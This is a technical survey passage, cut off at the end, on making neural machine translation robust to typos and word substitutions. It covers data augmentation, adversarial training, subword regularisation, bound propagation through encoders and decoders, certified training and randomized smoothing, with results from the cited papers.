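Training on real informal text improves translation of Reddit comments far more than training on perturbed sentences does. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation*, Li and Specia (2019) took a Transformer trained on about 41 million clean sentence pairs and trained it further on pairs from Reddit. For French-to-English translation, 19,000 pairs raised the score on Reddit comments from 34.41 to 40.16. For English-to-French, 36,000 pairs raised it from 30.12 to 36.15. Scores on news text fell by 0.57 for French-to-English and rose by 1.26 for English-to-French.

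Much of this gain probably comes from learning an informal style. Li and Specia also trained on transcripts of English talks paired with French translations. Careful human transcripts raised the score on English Reddit comments from 30.12 to 34.15, while transcripts by a speech recogniser, with a word error rate of about 32%, raised it only to 31.09. If the main benefit came from training on errors, the faulty transcripts should have done better.

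Some of the score differences on Reddit comments come from punctuation in the reference translations rather than from the source text. In a second set of comments, the French references used angle quotes and a different apostrophe from the training data. Changing these marks in the output to match the references added 3.24 to 4.36 BLEU.

### Training against the worst small shift

Random noise rarely includes the most damaging change, so one might train against that change directly. Finding the worst sentence is expensive, but finding an approximately worst shift of the word vectors is cheap. Let x be a source sentence, y its translation and θ the model's parameters. Let r be a list of shifts, one for each source token's vector. The loss ℓ(x, r, y; θ) is the negative log-probability of y after the shifts. The aim is then

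min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x, r, y; θ) ],

where E is the average over the training pairs and ε limits the length of all the shifts taken together. The inner maximisation plays the attacker and the outer minimisation trains the model.

Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019), in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, solve the inner problem in one step. Let aᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to token i's vector, and let a be all of these gradients joined together. For small shifts,

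ℓ(x, r, y; θ) ≈ ℓ(x, 0, y; θ) + a · r.

The dot product is largest when r points in the same direction as a and uses the whole budget, so the shift for token i is

rᵢ = ε · aᵢ / ‖a‖.

Suppose a sentence has two tokens with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4), and ε is 1. The concatenated gradient a has length 5, so the shifts are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), and the loss should rise by about 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The second token gets the larger shift because the loss is more sensitive to it.

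In general, the predicted rise is ε‖a‖. To a first approximation, then, training on the shifted input adds a penalty on the length of the gradient, which favours models whose loss changes slowly as the input vectors move. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which is any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Regularisation often improves results on new clean text, whether or not it helps with noisy text.

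In a translation model, one can also shift the vectors of the decoder's input, which during training is the earlier tokens of the correct translation. Sato and colleagues tried shifting the encoder's input, the decoder's, and both. They also tried a variant, virtual adversarial training, which looks for the shift that most changes the model's predictions instead of the one that makes the correct translation least likely. Shifting both inputs with this variant worked best, raising a Transformer's English–German BLEU score from 29.15 to 30.13. Over four language directions and two test sets, the gain was between 0.69 and 1.22 BLEU. But all the test sets were clean, so these results don't show whether the models became more robust.

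In a later paper on this method, *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) write that adversarial training for language tasks is meant to improve results on unperturbed text, not to make models robust. They limit the inner search to a few steps so that the shifts do not become too strong. Their version also accounts for how a change in the model's parameters changes the worst shift, which the usual method ignores when it updates the parameters. It raised scores on unperturbed text from 30.3 to 32.8 for English–Vietnamese, from 34.7 to 36.8 for German–English and from 38.2 to 39.7 for French–English, all with fewer than 225,000 training pairs.

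Small shifts in word vectors may also fail to prepare a model for real edits, because the distance between two words can exceed the largest shift allowed in training. Word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and small differences in each add up. If two vectors with 512 coordinates differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, the distance between them is 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3. Sato and colleagues set ε, the limit on the total shift, to 1 for the whole sentence, so no permitted shift could turn one of these words into the other. Changing three words by that much would need a total shift of about 3.9. No shift can reproduce a typo that changes the number of tokens, however large ε is. If no other real sentence lies within ε of the original, the model never trains on another sentence that someone could type.

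### Shifted vectors against real words

*Stability training* allows a direct comparison between small shifts and real words. *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2018) reports that replacing one word in each Chinese test sentence with a synonym changed 70% of the English translations. Its training method adds two losses to the usual one. The first trains the model to produce the correct translation from a perturbed sentence as well as from the original. The second uses a discriminator, a small network trained to detect from the encoder's vectors whether a sentence was perturbed, and trains the encoder to prevent that detection.

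They made perturbed sentences in two ways. One replaces about a fifth of the words, favouring words with similar vectors. The other adds a little random noise to every word's vector. These are the BLEU scores on the Chinese–English validation set, with five random changes per sentence in the noisy columns:

| Training | Clean | Words swapped | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
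| Ordinary | 41.38 | 32.96 | 28.65 | 21.03 |
| With replaced words | 43.57 | 36.16 | 31.77 | 30.42 |
| With noisy vectors | 44.44 | 35.81 | 30.90 | 24.57 |

Training on noisy vectors gave the best score on clean text and beat ordinary training in every test on noisy text. But almost all of its advantage over ordinary training was already present on clean text. With five replaced words, the ordinary model lost 20.35 points, the one trained on noisy vectors lost 19.87, and the one trained on replaced words lost only 13.15. With swapped or deleted words, the model trained on noisy vectors lost slightly more points than the ordinary one. This is what one would expect if noise in the vectors acts mainly as regularisation.

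The discriminator also improved the score less than the simpler loss did. When the perturbations were word replacements, training on perturbed sentences without the discriminator raised the clean score from 41.38 to 42.93, and the discriminator added another 0.64.

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, searched for harmful changes using only real words. For a randomly chosen quarter of the source words, a language model proposes ten replacements that fit the context. The method picks the one whose vector is closest to the direction of the gradient, which is likely to raise the loss. It then does the same to the earlier words that the decoder reads, favoring those most closely connected to the altered source words. The model is trained to predict the original translation despite these changes.

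On clean Chinese–English text, this training raised a Transformer's score by an average of 2.25 BLEU across the validation set and five test sets, with a largest gain of 2.8. For English–German, the gain was 1.04 for the smaller Transformer and 1.61 for the larger. Most of the improvement on clean text appears to come from altering the decoder's input. On the Chinese–English validation set, the language models used in training raised the score from 44.59 to 45.08 on their own. With the language models included, altering the source words gave 45.23, altering the decoder's input words gave 46.26, and altering both gave 46.95. The decoder may be learning to recover from its own mistakes, which helps with any source sentence.

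The method also reduced the harm from noise, though less than the raw scores suggest. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey replaced 15% of the words in the validation set with words that have similar vectors. This cut the ordinary Transformer's score by 8.88 points and their model's by 7.06. The score fell by 8.67 for a model trained with worst-case vector shifts and by 7.32 for one trained with the replaced-word version of stability training. In this experiment too, training on real words made the drop smaller, while shifting vectors made almost no difference.

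### When the altered sentence needs a different translation

Replacing a word in a training sentence can make the old translation wrong, a problem that typos mostly avoid. To illustrate how fragile models are, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey change "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence. If a model is trained on the changed sentence with a translation that still uses "he", it learns to ignore the word. A test that replaces words but keeps the old reference then rewards the model for ignoring them. Some of the advantage on replaced words in both papers may therefore come from a tendency to guess the original sentence.

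Michel and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the altered training sentences keep their meaning. They trained word-based recurrent models on the weighted loss

(1 − α) · ℓ(x, y) + α · ℓ(x′, y),

where x′ is an altered sentence with three changes chosen by gradient. With α = 1 the model sees only altered sentences. In one version, any word could replace another. In the other, the attack could only misspell words, usually by swapping letters.

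With α = 1, training on free word replacements lowered the French–English chrF score on clean text from 55.67 to 53.39, while training on misspellings left it almost unchanged at 55.60. Under the letter-swap attack, chrF fell by a relative average of 15.72% for the model trained on misspellings, compared with 23.60% for the ordinary model and 25.67% for the one trained on free replacements. With α = 0.5, training on misspellings slightly improved the clean score, to 55.88, and the attack lowered chrF by 16.08%. German and Czech followed the same pattern, with somewhat less protection at α = 0.5.

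These results favour alterations that preserve meaning, but they may not carry over to current systems. The attack misspells words so that they fall outside the vocabulary, and a word-based model typically represents all such words by the same symbol. The model could therefore have learned to translate sentences that contain an unknown word, which doesn't teach a subword model to recognise a misspelled word from its pieces.

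### Changing what the model reads

*Subword regularisation* shows the model several ways of splitting the same word during training. The text itself doesn't change, so the translation remains correct. One version, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the merges in byte-pair encoding, so that "lower" might appear as "low" and "er" in one pass and as "l", "ow" and "er" in the next. This makes the odd pieces that a typo produces more familiar to the model. *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2020) chooses the splits adversarially instead of at random.

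The two methods that handled typos better in Niu and colleagues' comparison were of this kind. But like training on artificial typos, they did not consistently improve results on Reddit comments.

Another option is to have the encoder read single characters instead of subword tokens. In Passban and colleagues' English–German experiment, misspelling 30% of the words lowered the character model's score by 42% and the subword model's by 58%. But the character model started with a lower score (26.07 against 28.46). After further training on misspelled text, it scored higher than the subword model on very noisy text (23.36 against 21.84) but still lower on clean text (27.24 against 28.80).

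Passban and colleagues also tried changing the network during training. In one design, a second encoder reads the correctly spelled sentence, and the main encoder learns to produce a similar representation of the misspelled one. With the subword model, this design scored 0.79 BLEU higher than ordinary further training at the highest noise level. Other designs made the decoder output the correct spellings as well as the translation, and no design was consistently best.

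Byte-level models read the stored bytes of the text, and visual-text models read an image of it. A typo usually changes only a small part of either input, whereas it may cause a subword tokeniser to split the whole word differently. Byte sequences are longer than token sequences, so they take longer to process. The character-based models that Belinkov and Bisk trained on clean text still failed on misspelled words, so using small units is not enough by itself to make a model robust.

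Another approach is to correct the source text without changing the translation model. Belinkov and Bisk ran text with natural errors through Google's spell-checker, accepted the first suggestion for each mistake, and translated the result with Google Translate. The score rose from 16.7 to 21.4 for French and from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, but fell from 12.3 to 11.2 for Czech. The checker often suggested many possible word forms for Czech, so the first was frequently wrong.

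Whether correction is worthwhile depends on how much the errors would have hurt the translation. Peters and Martins found that it brought large gains for OPUS, their small conventional model, but made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse. A corrector sometimes changes a word that was right, such as a rare name, and GPT-3.5 loses so little to typos that a few of these mistakes can outweigh the benefit of correction.

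Correcting the input before translation could in principle support a proof of robustness. If a deterministic corrector turns every sentence in the perturbation set P(x) into the same text, any deterministic translation system that receives this text will give the same output for all of them, however large or complicated the system is. The proof then only has to cover the corrector. But a corrector that merges many strings will also merge some that mean different things. If it turns both "form" and "from" into the same word, it protects against swapped letters, but the system can no longer translate both words correctly.

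### What large pretrained models stand to gain

The training experiments above used models no larger than the bigger version of the original Transformer, which is much smaller than current language models, so we can only infer how much the methods would help a large pretrained translator. They would probably help very little with typing errors in widely used languages, because GPT-3.5 already lost so little quality on these. They could help more where large models remain weak. GPT-3.5's quality fell several times more with Korean typos than with French ones, and Tower, an open model with seven billion parameters, lost far more than GPT-3.5 when the errors were in English.

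The gains from regularisation may also shrink as training data grows. Doubly adversarial training raised BLEU by an average of 2.25 with 1.2 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, but by 1.04 with 4.5 million English–German pairs and a model of the same size. The languages differ, so this is only weak evidence, but a model trained on far more text should overfit less.

Artificial typos add little computation because a simple program can insert them while the model trains. Methods that use gradients need extra passes through the network. Michel and colleagues report that their method made training less than twice as slow, and Cheng, Jiang and Macherey report an overhead of no more than 20% for generating their altered sentences. For a large model, one would probably apply either method only in a final stage of training. Neither slows down translation afterwards, whereas a separate corrector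 adds a step to every request.

Even when this training succeeds, it provides only empirical robustness. Ebrahimi and colleagues' model, trained on a random mixture of letter edits, scored less than half as well when an attacker chose the edits. Training against the attacker's edits should narrow this gap, but the one-step search only approximates the worst edit, so a better search may find one that still fools the model. Some methods for classifiers instead train the model to lower a provable upper limit on its worst loss, which requires a way to calculate that limit for the network.

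## Can guaranteed bounds be carried through an encoder and a decoder?

Bound propagation calculates the limit that such training needs. It starts from a region that contains every permitted input and computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each value in the network. If the original output still scores highest under the worst values within those bounds, no permitted change can alter it. This works well for small text classifiers, but translation models are harder because the bounds must stay tight through a deep encoder and then hold for every token the decoder chooses.

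### Drawing a box around the permitted words

Suppose a word and its two permitted substitutes have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0). Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, records only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It therefore replaces the three points with a box in which the first coordinate, x, lies in [0.5, 1] and the second, y, lies in [0, 0.4]. Suppose also that the model's output stays the same as long as x − y is positive. Inside the box, x − y is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which proves that neither substitute changes the output.

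The true minimum of x − y is 0.4, at (0.8, 0.4). The bound of 0.1 comes from the corner (0.5, 0.4), which is not the vector of any permitted word. The difference of 0.3 is slack. If the output depended on x − y staying above 0.2, the model would still be robust, but the method could not prove it.

Jia and colleagues put a separate box around each word of the sentence, which covers every combination of substitutes at once. Simple rules then carry the intervals through the network. If each input zⱼ lies within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ, the weighted sum Σ aⱼzⱼ + b lies within Σ |aⱼ|rⱼ of Σ aⱼcⱼ + b. The product of two uncertain numbers takes its extreme values at two of the four products of their endpoints. An attention weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

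highest weight at position c = exp(u_c) / [exp(u_c) + Σⱼ≠c exp(ℓⱼ)],

where ℓ and u are the lower and upper bounds on the scores. The calculation is fast. For one of their models, certifying 1,000 film reviews took 5 seconds, while a search for harmful substitutions in the same reviews took over three hours.

One box per word covers more than necessary if the attacker may change only a few words, because it includes sentences in which every word has changed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a smaller region. Let x₀ be the concatenated word vectors of the original sentence, and suppose one substitution shifts x₀ by a and another shifts it by b. Making both gives x₀ + a + b, which is the midpoint between x₀ + 2a and x₀ + 2b. So for up to δ substitutions, they multiply each single shift by δ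 and take the region whose corners are x₀ and the resulting points. This region contains every permitted combination, and its number of corners does not grow with δ. They pass the corners through the first layer and use ordinary intervals after that.

### Why depth makes the bounds useless

Intervals record the range of each value but not how values depend on each other. For example, two numbers a and b might both lie in [−1, 1]. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next recovers a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference of these results. The intervals for a + b and a − b are both [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic treats the two results as unrelated, so it returns [−2, 2] for a and b, which is twice the true width. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten pairs the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

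In real networks the growth can be much faster. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured how far one word's vector could move before interval bounds failed to certify a sentiment classifier's label. Each added layer shrank the average distance by a factor of about 310 to 1,400. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval bounds on the language model BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, also describe these methods as hard to scale to BERT, and use random sampling instead.

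### Training a network to have tight bounds

Certified training reduces the slack by making the bound part of what the model learns to minimise. Let ℓ(x, y) be the ordinary loss and u(x, y) the upper bound on the loss over all permitted inputs. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) · ℓ(x, y) + κ · u(x, y),

where κ sets the weight of the bound.

These are the results for a convolutional network that classifies film reviews. The second column shows how often it was still correct after a search for harmful substitutions, and the third how often intervals proved it correct for every permitted combination:

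| Training | Correct after attack | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews on which the model withstands every combination lies between the values in the two columns. With certified training, that range is less than one percentage point wide.

Jia and colleagues also trained a network with one attention layer to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Certified training raised its proven accuracy from 1.4% to 72.4%, so interval bounds can be carried through attention if the network is shallow. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words one after another, reached only 63.0% on film reviews, compared with 74.2% for the convolutional network. Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds become looser along the LSTM's longer chain of calculations, and a recurrent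 decoder also has such a chain.

Jia and colleagues add a layer that transforms each word's vector before they draw the box, so that training can arrange the permitted words to fit a box more closely. Without this layer, proven accuracy on development data never exceeded 52.2%. They also start training with small boxes and enlarge them gradually. Using full-size boxes from the beginning lowered accuracy by five points.

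Certified training also lowers accuracy on ordinary text. On film reviews, it reduced accuracy from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. Even on the clean reviews used for training, the certified model was only 86% accurate, and making the network deeper or wider did not help. The bound seems to restrict what the network can learn, which is a bad sign for translation because translation models must distinguish many more than two meanings.

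Huang and colleagues checked their models by brute force. They allowed up to three keyboard typos in a sentence, which gave as many as 1,436,026 altered versions, and tested every one:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct after attack | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On attacked sentences | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

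Training on attacked sentences gave slightly better results against the attack than certified training did, but an exhaustive check found typos that changed the model's prediction for most of the sentences that had withstood the attack. In one review, changing "seen" to "sern" reversed the prediction, although the attack had found no such typo. With certified training, interval bounds verified about as many sentences as the exhaustive check did, using two forward passes per sentence.

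Giving every word the same vector as its permitted substitutes would avoid the bound calculation, much like correcting the text before translation. But Jia and colleagues found that words linked by a chain of substitutes would all have to share one vector. This would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Straight lines instead of boxes

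Shi and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds for Transformers by tracking how each value depends on the input. They bounded each value above and below by linear functions of the word vectors that may change, rather than by fixed numbers. When two values depend on the same word, their bounds can then cancel. In the example with a + b and a − b, linear bounds give exactly [−1, 1], however many times the layers repeat.

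Products need an approximation, and attention is full of them, since each score is a sum of products of two vectors, a query and a key, that both depend on the input. If q lies in [ℓ_q, u_q] and k in [ℓ_k, u_k], then (q − ℓ_q)(k − ℓ_k) cannot be negative, and neither can (q − ℓ_q)(u_k − k). Multiplying out and rearranging gives two linear bounds:

ℓ_k·q + ℓ_q·k − ℓ_q·ℓ_k ≤ qk ≤ u_k·q + ℓ_q·k − ℓ_q·u_k.

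For example, let q = 1 + t and k = 2 − t, where t is an input between 0 and 1. Both q and k lie in [1, 2], so interval bounds place their product between 1 and 4. The linear lower bound is q + k − 1, which equals 2 because t cancels. The linear upper bound is 2q + k − 2 = 2 + t, which is at most 3. The true range is 2 to 2.25, so the linear bounds remove nearly three quarters of the interval bounds' excess width.

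To bound softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, Shi and colleagues bound the exponential of each score between two straight lines, sum these bounds to get the denominator, and treat the division as multiplication by a reciprocal. Tracing every bound back to the input through attention is slow because each position depends on all the others, so they carry bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through the rest. On models a quarter as wide as their main ones, this combined method took 24 to 27 seconds, compared with 140 to 181 seconds for working backwards throughout, and gave almost identical bounds. Working forwards throughout took about half as long as the combined method but gave much looser bounds.

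The next table shows how far, in Euclidean distance, one word's vector could move with the label still guaranteed not to change, averaged over ten restaurant and business reviews of at most 32 words. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest real word that changed the label.

| Transformer layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
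| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Actual robustness hardly changed with depth, but the share of it that linear bounds could prove fell from 48% to 7%. On a second set of reviews, it fell from 69% to 29%. Letting two words move at once lowered the certified distance of a three-layer network from 0.072 to 0.035, on sentences of at most 16 words. If each further layer halved the certified distance, a twelve-layer network would have about 1/500 of the three-layer distance. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that a certificate for a deep network would cover only movements far smaller than the distance between words.

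The conditions were also favourable. The models had a hidden size of 256, and their layer normalisation was simplified. This step normally divides by the standard deviation to rescale each layer's values, but Shi and colleagues removed the division because it loosened the bounds. Accuracy stayed about the same, but an existing translation model would have to be retrained without the division. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because the available methods could not give tight bounds for it.

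Bounding each attention weight separately loosens the resulting bounds, because it ignores that the weights add up to one. If two scores both lie in [0, 1], each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the two values being averaged are both 10, the result must be 10, but separate bounds allow anything from 5.4 to 14.6. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) explains that a later method, DeepT, includes the sum as a constraint. DeepT expresses each uncertain value in terms of shared variables called noise symbols, and merges some of them to keep the calculation manageable. The 2022 paper looks for the exact largest radius at which a Transformer is robust. Both it and the earlier work it describes deal with classifiers.

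In 2026, verification methods are still far from handling translation models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes Transformer verification as still "at a very early stage" and concentrates on better linear bounds for attention, including the product of queries and keys.

### Counting edits instead of measuring vectors

Boxes and linear bounds compare two sentences position by position, so they do not directly cover a typo that changes the number of tokens. One solution is an encoder that computes one vector per word from its letters, so that a typo within a word does not change the number of vectors. A seven-letter word has at most 383 other spellings within one edit, if the edit can use any of 26 letters, and one could compute all their vectors and draw a box around them. Jia and colleagues expect interval bounds to handle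 typos in principle, but point out that each word then has many more variants. Their synonym lists gave each word at most eight.

A Lipschitz constant offers a more direct route. Let m(x) be the margin by which the original output beats its closest rival, and let d(x, x′) be the Levenshtein distance between two strings. If a number L satisfies

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all strings, one edit can lower the margin by at most L. With a margin of 3.5 and L = 1.5, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, so the certified radius is two. Insertions and deletions count like any other edit, and once L is known, each certificate needs only one forward pass.

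It is difficult to find a small enough L. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid but pessimistic bound. If each of twelve layers can at most double a difference, the product is 4,096, although perhaps no real edit is doubled by all of them. Attention multiplies vectors together, and a product changes faster when its factors are larger, so attention has no fixed constant unless the size of the vectors is limited. The constant must also cover the tokeniser, where a single edit can replace one token with several. Networks that read characters and use simple layers are therefore the most natural candidates for this approach.

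### Following greedy decoding step by step

In principle, bound propagation can certify a greedily decoded translation in four steps. This is a theoretical argument and not a reported experiment.

1. Translate the original sentence x to obtain the output y, including its end-of-sentence token.
2. Compute bounds on the encoder's output vectors over the whole perturbation set P(x).
3. Give the decoder the tokens of y as its earlier output, and carry the bounds through to the scores at every position.
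4. At each position t, check that the score of yₜ minus the score of v stays above zero for every rival token v.

If every check succeeds, the prefix never changes, so the translation stays exactly the same. The end-of-sentence token needs a check too, since the output could otherwise continue.

Fixing the prefix simplifies the calculation because uncertainty then enters the decoder only through the encoder's vectors. In a Transformer's first decoder layer, the queries depend only on the prefix and are known exactly, so their products with the uncertain keys need no approximation. From the second layer onwards, queries, keys and values are all uncertain. The decoder's layers then add to the slack in the encoder's bounds.

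A 25-token translation with a 32,000-token vocabulary requires roughly 800,000 checks, but these are not the main obstacle, because each score is a weighted sum of the same final vector and a computer can check many of them together. Each check should bound the difference between two scores, not each score separately. If the chosen token's score ranges from 5 to 7 and a rival's from 4 to 6, but the two always rise and fall by the same amount, the chosen token is always ahead by 1 even though the ranges overlap.

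Long sentences are harder to certify because every token must pass. If the method certifies 98% of tokens and successes are independent, it certifies about 60% of 25-token translations (0.98²⁵) and 36% of 50-token translations. Under the same assumption, it would have to certify about 99.6% of tokens to certify 90% of 25-token translations. If successes are not independent, a 98% token rate could certify as many as 98% of 25-token translations when failures cluster in a few sentences, but only 50% when no sentence contains more than one failure.

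### When one token remains uncertain

If the seventh token fails its check, the proof that the output stays exactly the same covers only the first six tokens. The seventh token may never change, but the bounds cannot rule out an altered source that changes it. The checks on later tokens assume the original seventh token, so they apply only to altered sources that still produce it.

A method could follow each possible token as a separate branch, but two possible tokens at each of ten positions already give 1,024 prefixes. Enclosing the vectors of the possible tokens in a box would avoid the branching, but it would loosen the bounds further and make the next token harder to certify. Neither option would establish exact stability, though following the branches might still establish a weaker property.

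*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) uses a solver to try to prove that an image-captioning model cannot produce more than a given number of tokens under greedy decoding. Wang, Huang and colleagues wrote the model as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. At each step, every token has a variable that is 1 if the decoder chooses it and 0 otherwise. Constraints make these variables add up to 1 and ensure that the chosen token has the highest score. The next input is the sum of the token vectors, each multiplied by its variable, so only the chosen token's vector remains. The solver searches over all permitted images and every path the decoder could take.

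Given enough time, such a search gives an exact answer, but it takes a lot of computation even for a tiny model. Wang and colleagues used a model that took images of one to three handwritten digits as input and had a recurrent decoder with 32 hidden units. With 30 minutes per image, the solver could prove the limit when the permitted pixel changes were small, but it often ran out of time for larger changes. Wang and colleagues also attacked a German–English translation model but did not verify it.

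The networks in these deterministic proofs are small:

| Work | Network | Permitted change | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Shallow convolutional classifiers | Up to six replaced letters or synonyms | Two forward passes per sentence |
| Jia and colleagues | Small classifiers, hidden size 100 | Any combination of listed substitutes | 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews |
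| Shi and colleagues | Transformers with up to three layers | Shifts in one or two word vectors | 24–27 seconds on narrower models |
| Wang and colleagues | Digit captioner with a 32-unit decoder | A small change to every pixel | Up to 30 minutes per image |

By comparison, the translation Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and current language models are much larger. In 2019, Jia and colleagues called it an open question whether interval bounds could be useful for machine translation. None of the later work described here gives a bound for a complete translation model.

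The closest work on text-to-text models is *Profanity-Avoiding Training Framework for Seq2seq Models with Certified Robustness* (2021), in which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained a small recurrent encoder-decoder to rewrite positive reviews as negative ones. Its guarantee is narrower than the title suggests. The certificate comes from random noise instead of bound propagation, covers one decoding step at a time, and holds only while the encoder's output vector stays within a certified radius. Extending it to changes in the source sentence would require a bound on how far each edit moves that vector, which bound propagation through the encoder is supposed to provide.

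They tested the certificate by attacking the model to make it produce profanity. Of the successful attacks, 87% to 91% moved the encoder's vector beyond the certified radius, which they take as support for the certificate. But the other 9% to 13% succeeded from within the radius, which would be impossible if the certificate covered the whole output. The certificate for each step assumes that the earlier output tokens are unchanged, and some of these attacks may have changed one. Errors in estimating the radius could also have contributed.

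### Beam search

Certifying beam search requires bounds on whole hypotheses, which are partial translations with their total log-probabilities. With a beam size of four and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each step after the first has 128,000 possible extensions. One way to prove stability is to show that the search always keeps the same four extensions at each step and ranks the same one highest at the end. This takes about 512,000 comparisons per step, because each of the four kept extensions must score higher than each of the 127,996 discarded ones.

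The comparisons are also harder than in greedy decoding. Rival tokens after the same prefix share a softmax denominator, so greedy decoding can compare raw scores. Hypotheses with different prefixes have different denominators, which must also be bounded. Uncertainty also adds up over the tokens, so if each token's log-probability can be off by 0.1 in either direction, the total for 20 tokens can be off by 2. A method that tracks two hypotheses together can cancel the uncertainty from their shared prefix, but not from the tokens after they diverge.

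Training does not encourage a clear gap between the fourth-best and fifth-best hypotheses, so this comparison will often fail. The failure may not matter to the user, because the fifth hypothesis might never have become the final translation. But to prove that it would not have, the method would have to follow that hypothesis to the end of decoding.

### Good alternatives have small margins

Under exact stability, even a harmless change of wording counts as a failure, and words with good alternatives are among the hardest to certify. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to "begins" and 0.46 to "starts" because both are correct. The difference between their scores is ln(0.48/0.46), or about 0.04, so bounds with a slack of 0.05 could not certify the word even if no typo could change it.

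This problem rarely arises in sentiment classification, because the two labels mean opposite things and training pushes their scores apart. A translation model learns from text in which different translators chose different words, so training encourages it to divide its probability among them. Certified training could widen the margins by making the model assign much more probability to one wording. More sentences would then pass the test, but the training would also penalise other correct translations.

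## Can random noise and voting certify a translation?

Bound propagation follows every calculation inside a network, so its bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote. The winner's share of the votes determines how far the input can provably move before a different output could win. A bigger network makes this slower but does not weaken the proof. Smoothing is difficult to apply to translation because the model must still work on the altered copies and its outputs on them must agree.

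### The certificate for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for images. Let f be any classifier and let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + z) = c).

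Suppose that the winning label has probability p, which is more than half, and that an attacker shifts the input by a vector of length s. The proof uses no information about f except p, so it has to allow for the worst possible f. That classifier would give the winning label only to points that the noise reaches more easily from x than from the shifted input. These points lie behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, so only the noise in the direction of the shift matters. The boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the shift uses up s of that distance. The winning label therefore keeps a probability of at least

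Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

which stays above one half as long as s is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

This R is the certified radius. It is 1.28σ if 90% of noisy copies get the winning label, and 2.33σ if 99% do. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The radius grows slowly with the number of copies. When every copy gets the same label, 100 copies give a lower limit of about 0.933 and a radius of 1.5σ, while 100,000 copies give a radius of 3.8σ.

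On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly. For 49%, the label was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each certificate took 110 seconds. The certificate applies to g and not to f, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use g, which takes more computation and is less accurate. More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy further. With the best choice of σ for a radius of 3.0, the classifier labelled 44% of images correctly, and 12% were certified at that radius.

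### Replacing Gaussian noise with edits

As *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) points out, one cannot add Gaussian noise to a sequence of tokens. One can add it to the tokens' vectors, but the noise then has to be very strong. Suppose the vectors of two words are σ apart, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying a swap of one for the other requires p above Φ(1), or 84%. At that noise level, even an ideal decision rule that sees only the noisy vector mistakes one word for the other 31% of the time. This does no harm if the words are synonyms, but otherwise the model has to predict from the context which word the writer used.

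Most certificates for text therefore use random edits as the noise, and rely on a simple argument called coupling. Make one random copy of the original sentence x and one of the altered sentence x′, and let the same random choices drive both as far as possible. If the two copies come out identical with probability 1 − Δ, the model treats them identically at least that often. No output's probability can then differ between x and x′ by more than Δ, and a winner with probability p keeps its majority if

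p − Δ > 1/2.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 similar words. Suppose a word and its synonym each have a set of 100, and 90 words are in both sets. The random choices can then agree 90% of the time. If an attacker replaces several words, the overlaps multiply, so

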